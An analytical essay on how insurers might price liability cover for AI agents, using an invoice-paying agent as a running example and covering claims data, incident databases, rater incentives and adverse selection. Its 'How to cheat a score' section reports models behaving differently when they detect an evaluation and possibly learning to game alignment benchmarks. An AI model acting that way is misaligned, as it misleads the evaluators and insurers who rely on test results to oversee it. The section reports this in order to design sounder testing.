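Insurers also can't tell from a rising number of lawsuits alone whether the risk per customer is rising, because AI use is growing too. According to Testudo's data, American lawsuits over generative AI rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last year of that period. CSIS presents this as a reason for insurers to worry. But Trout and colleagues report that companies' spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025. If spending is a fair measure of use, there were about 40% fewer lawsuits per dollar than a year earlier.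 Spending is a crude measure, and lawsuits often come years after the event, so this doesn't show that AI became safer.

Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer that also carries the risk on AIUC's policies, asks customers about their AI governance as a condition of cover. Such questions typically concern who is responsible for an AI system, who approves its use and when a person has to check its work. The answers can cover things that a test of the agent does not, such as whether a clerk still reviews large payments. But the answers may be wrong, and underwriters may be too optimistic. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the surveys covered different groups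 and "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature".

A mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 people in its market found that underwriters collected little data on how customers use AI. Companies can buy ordinary technology liability cover with an AI endorsement. Proeve says insurers price this cover from revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims, as they would for payroll software. Two companies with the same revenue could pay the same premium even if one company's AI agent handles 10,000 invoices a year and the other's handles 200,000.

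CFC and Cowbell have both extended existing lines of insurance. Cowbell added AI factors to its cyber risk ratings in July, before launching its separate policy, but the public accounts don't show how much weight these factors get. CFC has announced that its policies cover AI, but not how a customer's use of AI changes the price.

Harbor, a start-up with a more ambitious plan, raised $10 million in October to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining losses with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Blocking the right decisions is difficult if it requires predicting which attempt at a familiar task will fail, because the predictors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested early in a run did little better than chance.

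### Do these measures predict claims?

Nobody has publicly shown that any of these measures predicts claims. Proeve says underwriters need a measurable feature of an AI system that tracks how often losses occur and how much they cost, and that works across a whole portfolio. It has seen no public demonstration of one. Leung and colleagues found no published record of how claims have developed for any of the AI products they studied. Armilla and AIUC had each been selling liability cover for less than two years.

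Insurers would need time to show that even a good measure predicts claims. Suppose 5% of customers with good test scores make a claim each year, compared with 10% of those with bad scores. An insurer would need about 430 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference after one year, at the usual 5% significance level. AIUC also has no uncertified customers for comparison because it certifies agents before insuring them, but it could compare certified customers by their scores.

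Some evidence weighs against relying on the controls that cyber insurers already check. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. In 329 of them (92%), no standard cyber control would have prevented or substantially reduced the harm. Such controls would have partly helped in the other 28. Hinton gives the example of an invented legal citation, which can cause a loss without anyone breaking into a computer. A secure login shows that the invoice agent has permission to make a payment, but not that the amount is right.

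Kenneally has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the incidents come from news reports, not insurance claims. The result concerns controls such as secure logins and software updates, so it doesn't show that questions about AI governance are useless. For example, requiring a person to approve large payments could prevent many of the invoice agent's losses.

Cyber insurance shows how badly a questionnaire can work when nobody checks the answers. According to Proeve, applicants would say they used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, but about half of them hadn't set it up properly. Insurers began to verify the answers after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

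Trout and colleagues argue that such checking reduces insurers' losses. They cite the best quarter of cyber insurers, which pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market as a whole. But they define the best quarter as the insurers with the lowest share, so there would be a gap even if those insurers had only been lucky. A fairer test would sort insurers by how closely they monitor customers, then compare their losses.

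### Gallagher Re's objection

*Anthropic's Fourth Way*, a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, says that current AI evaluation methods were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for it. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes Ed Pocock, the broker's head of cyber security, as saying that benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions. Insurers need to know how a model fails, how often, and whether many customers' systems could fail together.

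Gallagher Re also objects that developers increasingly shape their models around well-known tests, which raises the scores without necessarily making the models more reliable. If every developer prepares for the same tests, insurers may no longer be able to use the scores to tell a risky system from a safe one. Gallagher Re's other objection is that outsiders can't test some of the most capable models. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners, and although the UK's AI Security Institute published an evaluation, Gallagher Re says insurers need wider access. Without it, they may add a large loading to premiums for uncertainty.

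A month later, Trout and colleagues published what was in effect a reply, arguing that insurers should base prices on tests of the particular deployment until they have enough claims data. For the invoice agent, this would mean testing it on the company's own invoices, with its actual prompts and safeguards.

Such tests would answer much of the objection. A developer can't easily prepare a model for invoices it has never seen, and the results would give an error rate for the work the insurer is covering. Even if the agent used a restricted model, the insurer could test it through the customer's account, provided the model's supplier allowed that. The insurer would know less about how the model behaves elsewhere. It needs that information mainly to judge whether many customers could have losses at once, which it can't determine by testing one company's agent.

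The two sides agree in part, because Gallagher Re also wants better testing. *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026) reports that the company recommends realistic inputs, simulated attacks and repeated tests as models change. It also wants evaluators to measure how often a system hallucinates and how stable its decisions are. An error predictor trained on such data would be much more useful to an underwriter than one trained on exam questions.

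Cost is a more practical obstacle. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that thorough underwriting of AI still takes a lot of manual work, and that many customers won't tolerate it. An insurer might reasonably spend $20,000 testing the agent of a company that pays a $246,000 annual premium. It can't spend that much on a small company that pays $12,300, which will probably get a questionnaire unless the insurer can reuse tests it has already run on similar agents.

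## Where would the data on losses come from?

An error predictor is trained on graded errors, which don't show how many of the invoice agent's errors become claims or what a typical claim costs. To estimate both, the insurer needs records that track individual payments from the agent's log to the final settlement. Most of these records exist, but different companies hold them.

| Record | For the invoice agent | Who holds it |
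|---|---|---|
| Use | 200,000 invoices, 8,000 of them with new bank details | The company and, in part, the model's provider |
| Model version | The model, host, prompt and effort setting behind each payment | The vendor and the host; the company often doesn't know |
| Errors found | 1,000 wrong payments, minus any that nobody noticed | The company's accounts department |
| Harm | Money that never came back, late fees, a client's loss | The company, its suppliers and its clients |
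| Amount paid | 20 claims averaging $8,000 | The insurer, or only the company if it had no cover |

Someone also has to connect the logs, error reports and claims. Suppose an agent pays a forged invoice in March, the vendor replaces the model in April, and the real supplier complains in June. Unless the log shows which version made the payment, the insurer may blame the new model for the old one's mistake. Putting the same reference number on the log entry, the error report and the claim would prevent this, but the numbers are hard to add afterwards.

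Insurers start with very little of this information. CSIS notes that they can't see which models their customers run or what they use them for. Trout and colleagues list what a good incident database would contain, including the product version, the type of harm, the estimated loss, the root cause and logs of the agent's actions. Their list leaves out the number of tasks that went well, which an incident report can't supply. An insurer that knew about 20 costly payments but not about the 200,000 invoices couldn't work out a price per invoice. Trout and colleagues suggest getting usage figures from the companies that provide the models.

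### What 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits show

Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research organisation, looked for AI losses in public records for their September 2026 report, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*. They used 713 generative AI incidents from the AI Incident Database and 249 lawsuits from the Database of AI Litigation. According to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), 599 of the incidents (84%) involved misinformation or deepfakes. In 150 of the lawsuits (60%), plaintiffs accused developers of violating intellectual property rights or training their models improperly.

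Deepfake incidents and copyright suits don't help much in pricing insurance for the invoice agent. Deepfake incidents usually involve someone successfully using AI for a bad purpose, and copyright suits are about how a developer built its model. That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits. Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that companies that merely use AI barely appear in the data so far.

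This doesn't show that those companies have few losses. Perhaps only two accounts departments know about a duplicate payment, while anyone can see a fake video of a politician. Thousands of writers and artists have similar complaints against a few rich developers, which makes a lawsuit worthwhile, but a supplier that is paid twice has no reason to sue. A company that loses its own money can sue only a fraudster, whom it may never find, or the vendor, whose contract probably limits the damages. A client who loses money has a better case, but Trout and colleagues note that many AI disputes settle out of court.

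The counts also depend on the source. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 AI lawsuits by American consumers in 2025 alone, more than three times as many as in the whole database that RAND used. The two sources probably define an AI lawsuit differently, so an insurer that took its lawsuit count from one and its trend from the other could calculate a meaningless rate.

### Losses hidden in other policies

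Insurers' own claims files are a better source because they show what the insurer paid. But they often don't show whether AI was involved, according to *Artificial intelligence: loss scenarios and claims developments*, a November 2026 report by the business insurer Allianz Commercial. The report calls AI losses "frequently underreported, difficult to quantify or attribute", as quoted in Hinton's *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026). Insurers may record them as cyber, product liability or crime losses, or as claims against a company's directors. AI came second in Allianz's 2026 ranking of business risks, but *Allianz* (2026), a copy of the company's announcement on LiveNews.co.nz, puts it outside the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data.

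Part of the problem is that employees use AI tools without approval, or use AI features built into other software, and no one records it. Most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI claims, but Allianz is building a system that classifies them by cause across all its types of insurance.

Allianz describes the confirmed losses as the tip of the iceberg, but it hasn't publicly estimated the size of the rest. Allianz's *AI Risk*, published a few months earlier, refers to a "grey area" in which AI probably contributed to a loss but nobody can prove it. This area is plausibly large, although insurers benefit when customers worry about uninsured risks.

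Insurers have already paid many of these hidden losses, which are somewhere in the totals for crime or cyber insurance. An insurer could therefore reread a sample of old claims and add a question about AI to its claims form. A simple yes or no wouldn't be enough, though. Allianz divides AI losses into four categories, and an error predictor is relevant to only some of them:

| Allianz's category | An example | Would predicting the agent's errors help? |
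|---|---|---|
| Direct AI loss | The agent pays an invoice twice | Yes |
| AI-related loss | Investors sue because executives exaggerated what the agent could do | No |
| AI-accelerated loss | A criminal uses AI to forge a convincing invoice | Only if the agent should have caught it |
| AI-dependency loss | The agent's host goes down and nobody remembers how to pay suppliers by hand | No |

Allianz handled a case of the last kind. An outage hit a large retailer's supply-chain platform, and warehouses that relied on AI had to switch to paper. Workers picked the wrong products and deliveries were late, although no AI system had made a mistake. If an insurer grouped such losses with duplicate payments, it would overestimate the cost of an AI error.

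### Counting incidents without counting use

Journalists and volunteers supply the reports in the AI Incident Database, so its contents depend partly on what they find interesting. Growing public attention brings in more reports even if AI is no more dangerous. But as AI becomes routine, chatbot mistakes stop being news. Trout and colleagues suspect that the second effect is much stronger. Some failures also go unnoticed because an agent can keep producing plausible but wrong output without crashing.

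Lawsuits are often filed long after the harm, which can make a growing technology look safer than it is. Suppose use of AI triples every year and each million tasks eventually lead to ten lawsuits: two in the same year, five in the next and three in the year after that. In a year with 9 million tasks, people file 18 suits over that year's tasks, 15 over the previous year's 3 million, and 3 over the 1 million before that. Dividing the 36 suits by 9 million tasks gives a rate of four per million, less than half the true rate of ten. Actuaries normally correct for such delays by studying how claims from earlier years accumulated, but there are hardly any earlier years of AI insurance claims to study.

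Public records rarely give costs either, since settlements are often confidential and news stories may not mention money. The amounts that do become public tend to be unusually large, so their average would be much higher than the cost of an ordinary claim.

AIUC has tried to supply the missing usage figures. For the report by Trout and colleagues, it built one index of incidents and another of usage. The incident index combines the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and the abuse reports and account bans that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. The usage index combines the numbers of chatbot users and tokens processed with companies' spending on AI models. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year. Over the two years, incidents roughly quadrupled while usage grew about 20-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

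AIUC found that the decline held when it left out any one or two of the data series. That is a useful check, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that most of the series share, such as underreporting. The indices cover only three years, with some of the 2023 data missing. They also combine banned accounts, which may represent harms that someone prevented, with lawsuits, which allege harms that happened. Counting tokens overstates the growth in use because newer models process many more of them to reason through the same task.

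The size of the decline depends on which data are used. The combined index implies that incidents per unit of use fell by more than half each year. But when AIUC compared only OpenAI's moderation actions with the number of messages its users sent, the ratio fell by 12.5% from 2024 to 2025. OpenAI may have become better at catching abuse, which would hide an improvement in safety.

Trout and colleagues discuss most of these weaknesses and argue only that usage is growing faster than incidents. Insurers therefore have a reason not to assume that insurance claims will grow as fast as usage, but they can't set a price from the index, because it measures neither how often businesses' AI systems fail nor what the failures cost. If the average incident became five times as expensive, an 80% fall in incidents per use would leave the expected loss per use unchanged.

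### When acting on a prediction hides the result

Acting on an error predictor can also make a company's own records misleading. Suppose the predictor flags all 8,000 invoices with new bank details, and a clerk pays them by hand. The agent would have mishandled about 800 of them. The agent's log now covers only the other 192,000 invoices, with about 192 errors, so its error rate appears to be 0.1%, when it would have been about 0.5% on all the invoices.

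Researchers call this problem selective labels, because people learn the outcome, or label, only for the cases they let through. An insurer using this log would charge about a fifth of the earlier premium. That might be fair while the clerk is there, but errors would rise fivefold if the company stopped checking. A predictor trained on the log would have no examples of the riskiest invoices. If the vendor's next model could handle new bank details perfectly, nobody would find out, and the company would keep paying $40,000 a year for the checks.

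The company could have the agent prepare each flagged payment without sending it, then compare the result with the clerk's. If the clerk worked without seeing the agent's answer, this would show whether the agent was wrong, but not whether a supplier would have returned the money or whether the mistake would have led to a claim.

To learn how often the agent gets flagged invoices wrong, the company has to let some of those payments through. Suppose 2,000 of the flagged invoices are for less than $100. The company picks 400 of them at random and lets the agent pay them, but blocks any transfer above $100 in case the agent misreads a decimal point. If the agent gets 10% wrong, the company can expect about 40 errors, which would cost less than $4,000 even if nobody returned any money. The measured error rate would usually fall between 7% and 13%, which is accurate enough to notice if a new model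 had cut the rate to 1%.

Random selection also lets the insurer estimate the total. If q is the chance that the company let a particular invoice through, each error in the sample counts as

1/q errors.

Here q is 1 in 5, so 40 errors in the sample imply about 200 among all 2,000 small invoices. The formula would still work if the company chose a higher q for the smallest invoices and a lower one for the rest, but not if a clerk let through only the invoices that looked safe.

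The sample provides little evidence about large losses. Criminals seldom forge $90 invoices, and a company may write off a $90 mistake but file a claim for a $90,000 one. It's better to have the agent prepare large payments without sending them. The company should also get the insurer's written agreement before starting the experiment, or the insurer could refuse a claim because the company had knowingly skipped a check. It shouldn't experiment with a client's money unless the client agrees.

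### How much data is enough?

Good records from one company still wouldn't settle the price. With the claim sizes assumed earlier, the relative uncertainty in an estimate of expected losses is about

√(5/N),

where N is the number of claims. The 5 comes from the variation in claim sizes. With 20 claims, the uncertainty is 50%. Reducing it to 10% takes 500 claims, which means a year of data from 25 companies like this one, or from 500 companies that each expect one claim a year. Few insurers have that many similar AI customers, so there is a good case for sharing data.

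CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Trout and colleagues recommend something similar. The model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports and protects the identity of the people who make them. CSIS considers the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and says the others depend on it, because it would supply the missing data on the frequency and size of losses.

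Voluntary reports seem unlikely to give insurers a reliable measure of losses. If the number of reports doubled, agents might be making more mistakes, or people might be more willing to report them. Removing names also makes it hard to match a report to a later claim. A database of these reports would be more useful for spotting new kinds of failure. If three companies reported that the same trick in a forged invoice had fooled their agents, insurers could warn their other customers before most of the claims came in.

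Compulsory reporting would help more with the largest losses. Trout and colleagues want governments to require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, as American securities rules already do for cyberattacks. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but much of that information will go only to regulators.

A database shared by insurers would be better for pricing because insurers know what they paid. In 2021, large cyber insurers set up a partnership called CyberAcuView, which gives members analysis of their combined data. Trout and colleagues say American antitrust law lets insurers pool claims data, so the main obstacle is their reluctance to help competitors. They argue that AI insurers lose little by sharing, because their data will soon be out of date. But pooled data goes out of date just as quickly, so members would have to contribute it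 within weeks rather than once a year.

The insurers would also have to agree on how much detail to record. Reviewers of the report by Trout and colleagues worried that a system covering every industry would be too burdensome, and the report suggests using general categories of failure. Those categories may be too broad for pricing, since "reliability failure" would cover both a duplicate payment and Air Canada's invented refund policy. Insurers could start with a single use of AI, such as payment agents, and record the number of payments, the model version, the error, the recovery and the final cost.

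### Anaesthesia and nuclear power

The most encouraging precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which the American Society of Anesthesiologists and malpractice insurers created after premiums rose in the 1970s. A closed claim is one that the insurer has finished with, so its cost is known. Researchers study confidential files from many insurers to find out what went wrong and develop safer practices. Trout and colleagues report that anaesthetists who adopted these practices had their premiums cut by 15% to 25%. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims for death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 32% by the 1990s.

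Trout and colleagues describe the project as a widely recognised cause of the improvement. Anaesthetists also got better monitoring equipment over the same decades, so it's hard to say how much came from studying claims. The project also gives more support for using claims to prevent losses than to price them, because a collection of claims leaves out the operations that went well and so can't by itself give the risk of an operation. Anaesthesia changed slowly enough for lessons from old claims to remain useful, but a vendor may replace the model behind an AI agent several times before a lawsuit over the agent closes. The lessons about clerks and bank transfers could still apply.

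The early nuclear insurers, who had very few losses to learn from, put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, according to Trout and colleagues. A government report from the same period estimated 1 in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. The insurers employed engineers and inspected the plants, which probably made up for some of the missing data.

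An estimate within the right order of magnitude can still be several times too high or too low, and it is hard to check when accidents are rare. If a country has had three serious accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about a fifth to three times the observed rate. The invoice agent's insurer would lose money if losses were only 1.6 times what it expected. With an estimate as rough as the nuclear insurers', it would have to charge much more than $246,000 or offer a low limit until it had enough claims to estimate losses more accurately.

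## Who would build the predictor, and who would gain by distorting it?

With shared records, someone could train a much better error predictor for payment agents, but nearly everyone in a position to do it would gain from scores that lean one way. The company using the invoice agent wants a low predicted error rate as much as the vendor does, because it pays the premium. There are at least six possible owners:

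| Owner | What it can see | Who pays it | Which way it would lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's workings and use by many customers, but rarely what an error cost | Customers who buy the agent | Too few errors |
| Deployer | Its own invoices, corrections and losses | Itself | Too few errors on an insurance application |
| Insurer | Claims, and whatever customers agree to show | Policyholders | Too many when setting prices, too few when chasing sales |
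| Paid rating firm | What its client submits | Usually the client | Too few errors |
| Public body | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers | Probably too many, since people blame it for failures it missed |
| Insurer-funded laboratory | Systems it buys, and claims from many insurers | Insurers as a group | Towards failures that cost insurers money |

A deployer can observe its own errors better than anyone else, and it has good reason to measure them honestly when the results stay private. But it could run an accurate predictor for its accounts department and report a lower error rate on its insurance application.

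An insurer's bias is harder to predict. Exaggerated error rates would justify higher premiums, but a competitor with a better predictor could then take the safest customers. Proeve, in Insurance Thought Leadership, argues that the data stops being independent when the evaluator is also the insurer, as at Armilla and AIUC. Both, however, sell policies whose losses other insurers cover. Agencies of this kind usually earn a commission on premiums, so they can gain business from lenient scores without paying the resulting claims. Holding back part of the commission until claims are known would reduce this incentive.

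Outside assessors have a different problem. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance in the UK alone, few if any of them certified by the national accreditation service. These firms have a reputation to protect but don't pay when an assessment turns out wrong. Insurers do, so Trout and colleagues conclude that they have the stronger reason to get it right. The argument is good, but insurers have badly misjudged risks even when their own money was at stake.

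### When the scored company pays

Proeve proposes an independent scorer between the insurer and the customer, like a credit rating agency between a lender and a borrower. Rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating.

Bond rating agencies used to charge investors rather than issuers. In 1970, Moody's began charging companies that issued bonds, while S&P charged only investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Before 1974, S&P's ratings were lower on average than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

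By 2006, the credit rating agencies depended heavily on fees from banks that sold mortgage securities and could take their next security to a competing agency. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating that year, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. The agencies' dependence on these fees can't explain all of the downgrades, because the fall in house prices also surprised investors who had strong reasons to be careful.

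Having to pay for mistakes evidently doesn't ensure that an insurer measures a risk well. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI site, says that insurers guaranteed mortgage securities they couldn't properly assess, and that some needed bailouts. Their guarantees also made the securities more attractive to investors.

Changing how assessors are chosen and paid can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their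 pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much the source of the pay mattered by itself. AI insurers could copy all of the changes by paying into a central fund that randomly assigns an assessor to each customer, pays the assessor a fixed fee, and has some assessments repeated.

### Laboratories that insurers fund

Insurers have paid for independent testing before. Trout and colleagues describe how property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electric wiring was causing new kinds of fire. The laboratory researched the hazards, wrote standards and certified equipment. Insurers came to treat its mark as a test of whether they could cover a product, and lawmakers later wrote the mark into law.

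Car insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which crashes cars and publishes ratings. In a rollover, the risk of death or serious injury is 27% lower in cars from model years 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted. The comparison alone can't prove that, because cars changed in many other ways over those years.

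The IIHS generally buys its test cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't send in a specially strengthened one. A laboratory testing AI agents could similarly open an ordinary customer account without telling the vendor. It could also split the cost of testing among the insured companies that use the same model. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) reports that running Artificial Analysis' general index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, which would be about $5 each for 1,000 companies.

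A laboratory funded by insurers would still have little reason to study losses that policies exclude or that fall below the deductible, even if those losses add up to a lot for customers. It might also favour safeguards that cost customers more than they save, though Trout and colleagues reply that insurers don't want to burden the companies they sell to.

Getting insurers to fund a laboratory that tests AI agents may be harder, since each insurer would benefit from the work whether or not it contributed. A car design also stays on sale for years, while this laboratory would have to repeat much of its work every few months.

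### How to cheat a score

People can tune a system to its test without lying. The IIHS began testing crashes in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough for the top rating on the passenger's side.

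Similarly, if a predictor treats blurry scans as a sign of likely errors, the vendor could add software that sharpens every image before it reaches the predictor. The predicted error rate would fall even if the agent misread just as many decimal points. Comparing the predictions with a random sample of audited payments would expose this, and retraining the predictor on those payments would fix it until the vendor found another way to lower the predicted rate.

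A developer can also submit a version for testing that differs from the one it releases. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and that version came second. The version Meta had released to the public was ranked later and came 32nd. An insurer can avoid this problem by testing through the customer's own account and checking that the version in the payment log matches the one it tested.

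Even the right version may act differently during a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI that showed how models' awareness of evaluation changes their behaviour. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it's hard to tell whether training only taught models to game the benchmarks developers use to check alignment. To make a test look like ordinary work, an insurer could mix test invoices in with real ones and block the transfers for the test invoices.

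A simpler way to report a low error rate is to choose easy tasks. A company that left invoices with new bank details out of its sample could report a rate of 0.1% without lying, even if its rate across all invoices was 0.5%. The insurer should therefore draw the sample itself from the full payment log. It should also keep its reference invoices hidden and replace them often, because anyone who runs the agent on them can save a copy.

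A company can also shop among honest raters. Suppose three raters estimate its error rate without bias, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 20% of the true rate. If the company shows the insurer only the lowest estimate, it will understate the true rate by about 17% on average. For the agent with a true rate of 0.5%, the premium would fall from $246,000 to about $204,000 with no change in expected losses. Insurers could require applicants to disclose every score they had bought, but a rule that the insurer chooses the rater would be easier to enforce.

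Penalties for false statements have to be large if audits are rare. A company that reports an error rate of 0.5% when it knows the rate is 0.8% saves about $148,000 a year in premiums. If the insurer audits one customer in ten and always catches the lie, the penalty has to exceed $1.48 million to make lying unprofitable. If it audits one in four, a penalty of about $590,000 is enough. The insurer must also allow for chance, since an audit will sometimes find a higher error rate than an honest company forecast.

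Insurers can already punish a misstatement severely by voiding the policy. In 2022 Travelers asked an American court to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides then agreed to cancel it. But when a company loses its cover, the people it has harmed may go unpaid, so a fine or a higher premium is often a better remedy for a small misstatement.

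### Careful and careless customers in one pool

A little cheating can do more damage than the lost premiums suggest, because it can drive away honest customers. Suppose the earlier pricing example, with the same loadings, has 100 careful companies (expected losses of $64,000 a year each) and 100 careless ones ($256,000). Each company knows which kind it is and will pay up to twice its expected losses for full cover, so the careful ones will pay up to $128,000 and the careless ones up to $512,000.

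At a single price of $246,000, the careful companies all leave, and the price for the rest rises to $394,000. The careful companies would have paid the $98,000 it costs to cover them, but nobody offers them that price.

Now suppose the insurer offers a lower price to companies with a good score:

| What the insurer has | Price for a company with a good score | Do careful companies buy? |
|---|---|---|
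| No score | $246,000, charged to everyone | No |
| A score that is right 80% of the time | $158,000 | No |
| A score that is right 95% of the time | $113,000 | Yes |
| The 95% score, after six more careless companies cheat their way to a good result | $129,000 | No |
| A perfect score | $98,000 | Yes |

The 80% score is informative, but it doesn't bring back any careful customers. Twenty careless companies get good scores along with 80 careful ones, and the careless companies' claims push the price too high for the careful ones. In this example, the score has to be right at least 90% of the time to bring them back. With the 95% score, five careless companies get good scores by mistake and the market survives, but if six more cheat, all the careful companies leave again. Real companies differ in how much they'll pay, so they would leave gradually.

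The insurer could also separate the two groups without a score, by offering a choice between full cover at $394,000 and a cheap policy with a large deductible. Companies that expect many claims dislike deductibles more. But to keep careless companies from choosing the cheap policy, the deductible has to make customers bear about 72% of their expected losses, assuming that they value each dollar of cover as before. Careful companies would then pay about $28,000 for cover of the remaining 28%. They'd be slightly better off than with no insurance, but much worse off than if they could prove that they were careful. The builder of a reliable predictor could sell them that proof.

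Deductibles also reduce moral hazard, which a score for the agent can't detect. The company in the earlier example spends $40,000 a year having a clerk check its riskiest invoices, which cuts its expected losses from $160,000 to $58,000. With full cover at a fixed premium, it could save $40,000 by stopping the checks, and the insurer's expected claims would rise by $102,000. Based on expected costs alone, the company will keep checking only if it bears at least 39% of its losses. Alternatively, the insurer could inspect the clerk's records from time to time, which would let it offer fuller cover.

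### When an accurate score leaves a company without cover

Insurance works partly because nobody knows exactly who will have losses. Imagine a small importer with 10,000 invoices a year, many of them handwritten, whose agent gets 3% wrong. Its expected losses are $48,000, but it pays only $12,300 if the insurer charges every company of its size the same premium. An accurate score would raise its premium to about $74,000, and it might then go without cover or find that no insurer will take it.

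Sometimes that is the right result, because the high price gives the importer a reason to switch to a better agent or have staff pay the handwritten invoices, if it can. But if its suppliers can't send anything better, the importer and any clients who might have relied on its cover lose that cover over a problem the importer can't fix. An insurer could still offer a policy that excludes the handwritten invoices, since the predictor shows which tasks cause the errors. A government that considered the agent's work important could subsidise a pool for companies that ordinary insurers refuse, though this would also reduce the pressure on those companies to improve.

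Wrong scores do more harm when everyone uses the same predictor. Suppose each of four insurers uses its own and wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all four reject only 1 good applicant in 160,000. If they share one predictor with the same error rate, all four reject 1 in 20. A single well-funded laboratory would therefore need to give companies a quick way to challenge a score and get a fresh test.

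### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurers had much the same incentives when they assessed their customers' defences. For years, most relied on questionnaires whose answers were often wrong, as the earlier account of multi-factor authentication showed. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to competition, because an insurer that demands better security loses customers to one that doesn't. They argue that earlier agreement among insurers on minimum requirements might have reduced the surge in ransomware that led to an abrupt swing in premiums in 2020 and 2021.

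Cyber insurance also has independent scores. BitSight and SecurityScorecard rate a company from the outside, using signs such as open network ports, security certificates and malware infections. They don't need the customer's cooperation, which makes some kinds of cheating harder. Proeve doubts that this can work for AI. An outsider could test how well a public chatbot resists malicious instructions, but couldn't see how much money the invoice agent is allowed to send or when a clerk has to approve a payment. An AI score therefore requires inside information, which customers worry an insurer will use against them when they claim.

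Insurers may not want the information either. Proeve learned while working at a cyber insurance agency that it was "better not to know" about weaknesses in a client's network. If the agency scanned the network, found a weakness and did nothing, the client could later sue it for negligence. Proeve expects this problem to be worse for AI, because weaknesses are harder to define and may have no patch.

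This is one person's experience, and other insurers do scan their customers. But the incentive would still apply to an insurer whose predictor showed that a client's agent would pay almost any invoice marked "urgent". An outside laboratory could reduce the problem by sending every result to the customer and the insurer at the same time, under a contract that makes the customer responsible for acting on it. The insurer could then adjust the price without having to repair the agent.

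Sources disagree about whether cyber insurers have made their customers safer. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* calls cyber insurance a central motivator of better security, but cites no study. In *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020), Woods and Moore found that insurers rarely put basic security procedures into their contracts and offered discounts too small to give customers much reason to invest in security. Insurers have since tightened their requirements after the ransomware losses, so these findings may understate what they do now.

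Insurers could test a new requirement by introducing it for a randomly chosen group of customers a few months before the rest, then comparing the two groups' losses. Comparing insured and uninsured companies would be inconclusive, because companies that buy insurance may already be more careful, or more exposed. AI insurers could run these tests from the start, when they have few established rules to change.

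Cyber cover also remains thin. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that insurance covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in an average breach. Insurers pass about half of their cyber premiums and the accompanying risk on to reinsurers. This halves what an insurer gains from preventing a loss, so reinsurers may have to insist on better measurement.

### Who may publish what an evaluator finds

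Outside evaluators depend on developers for access to the underlying models. Two of the largest developers recently gave evaluators more access, on different terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the results, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

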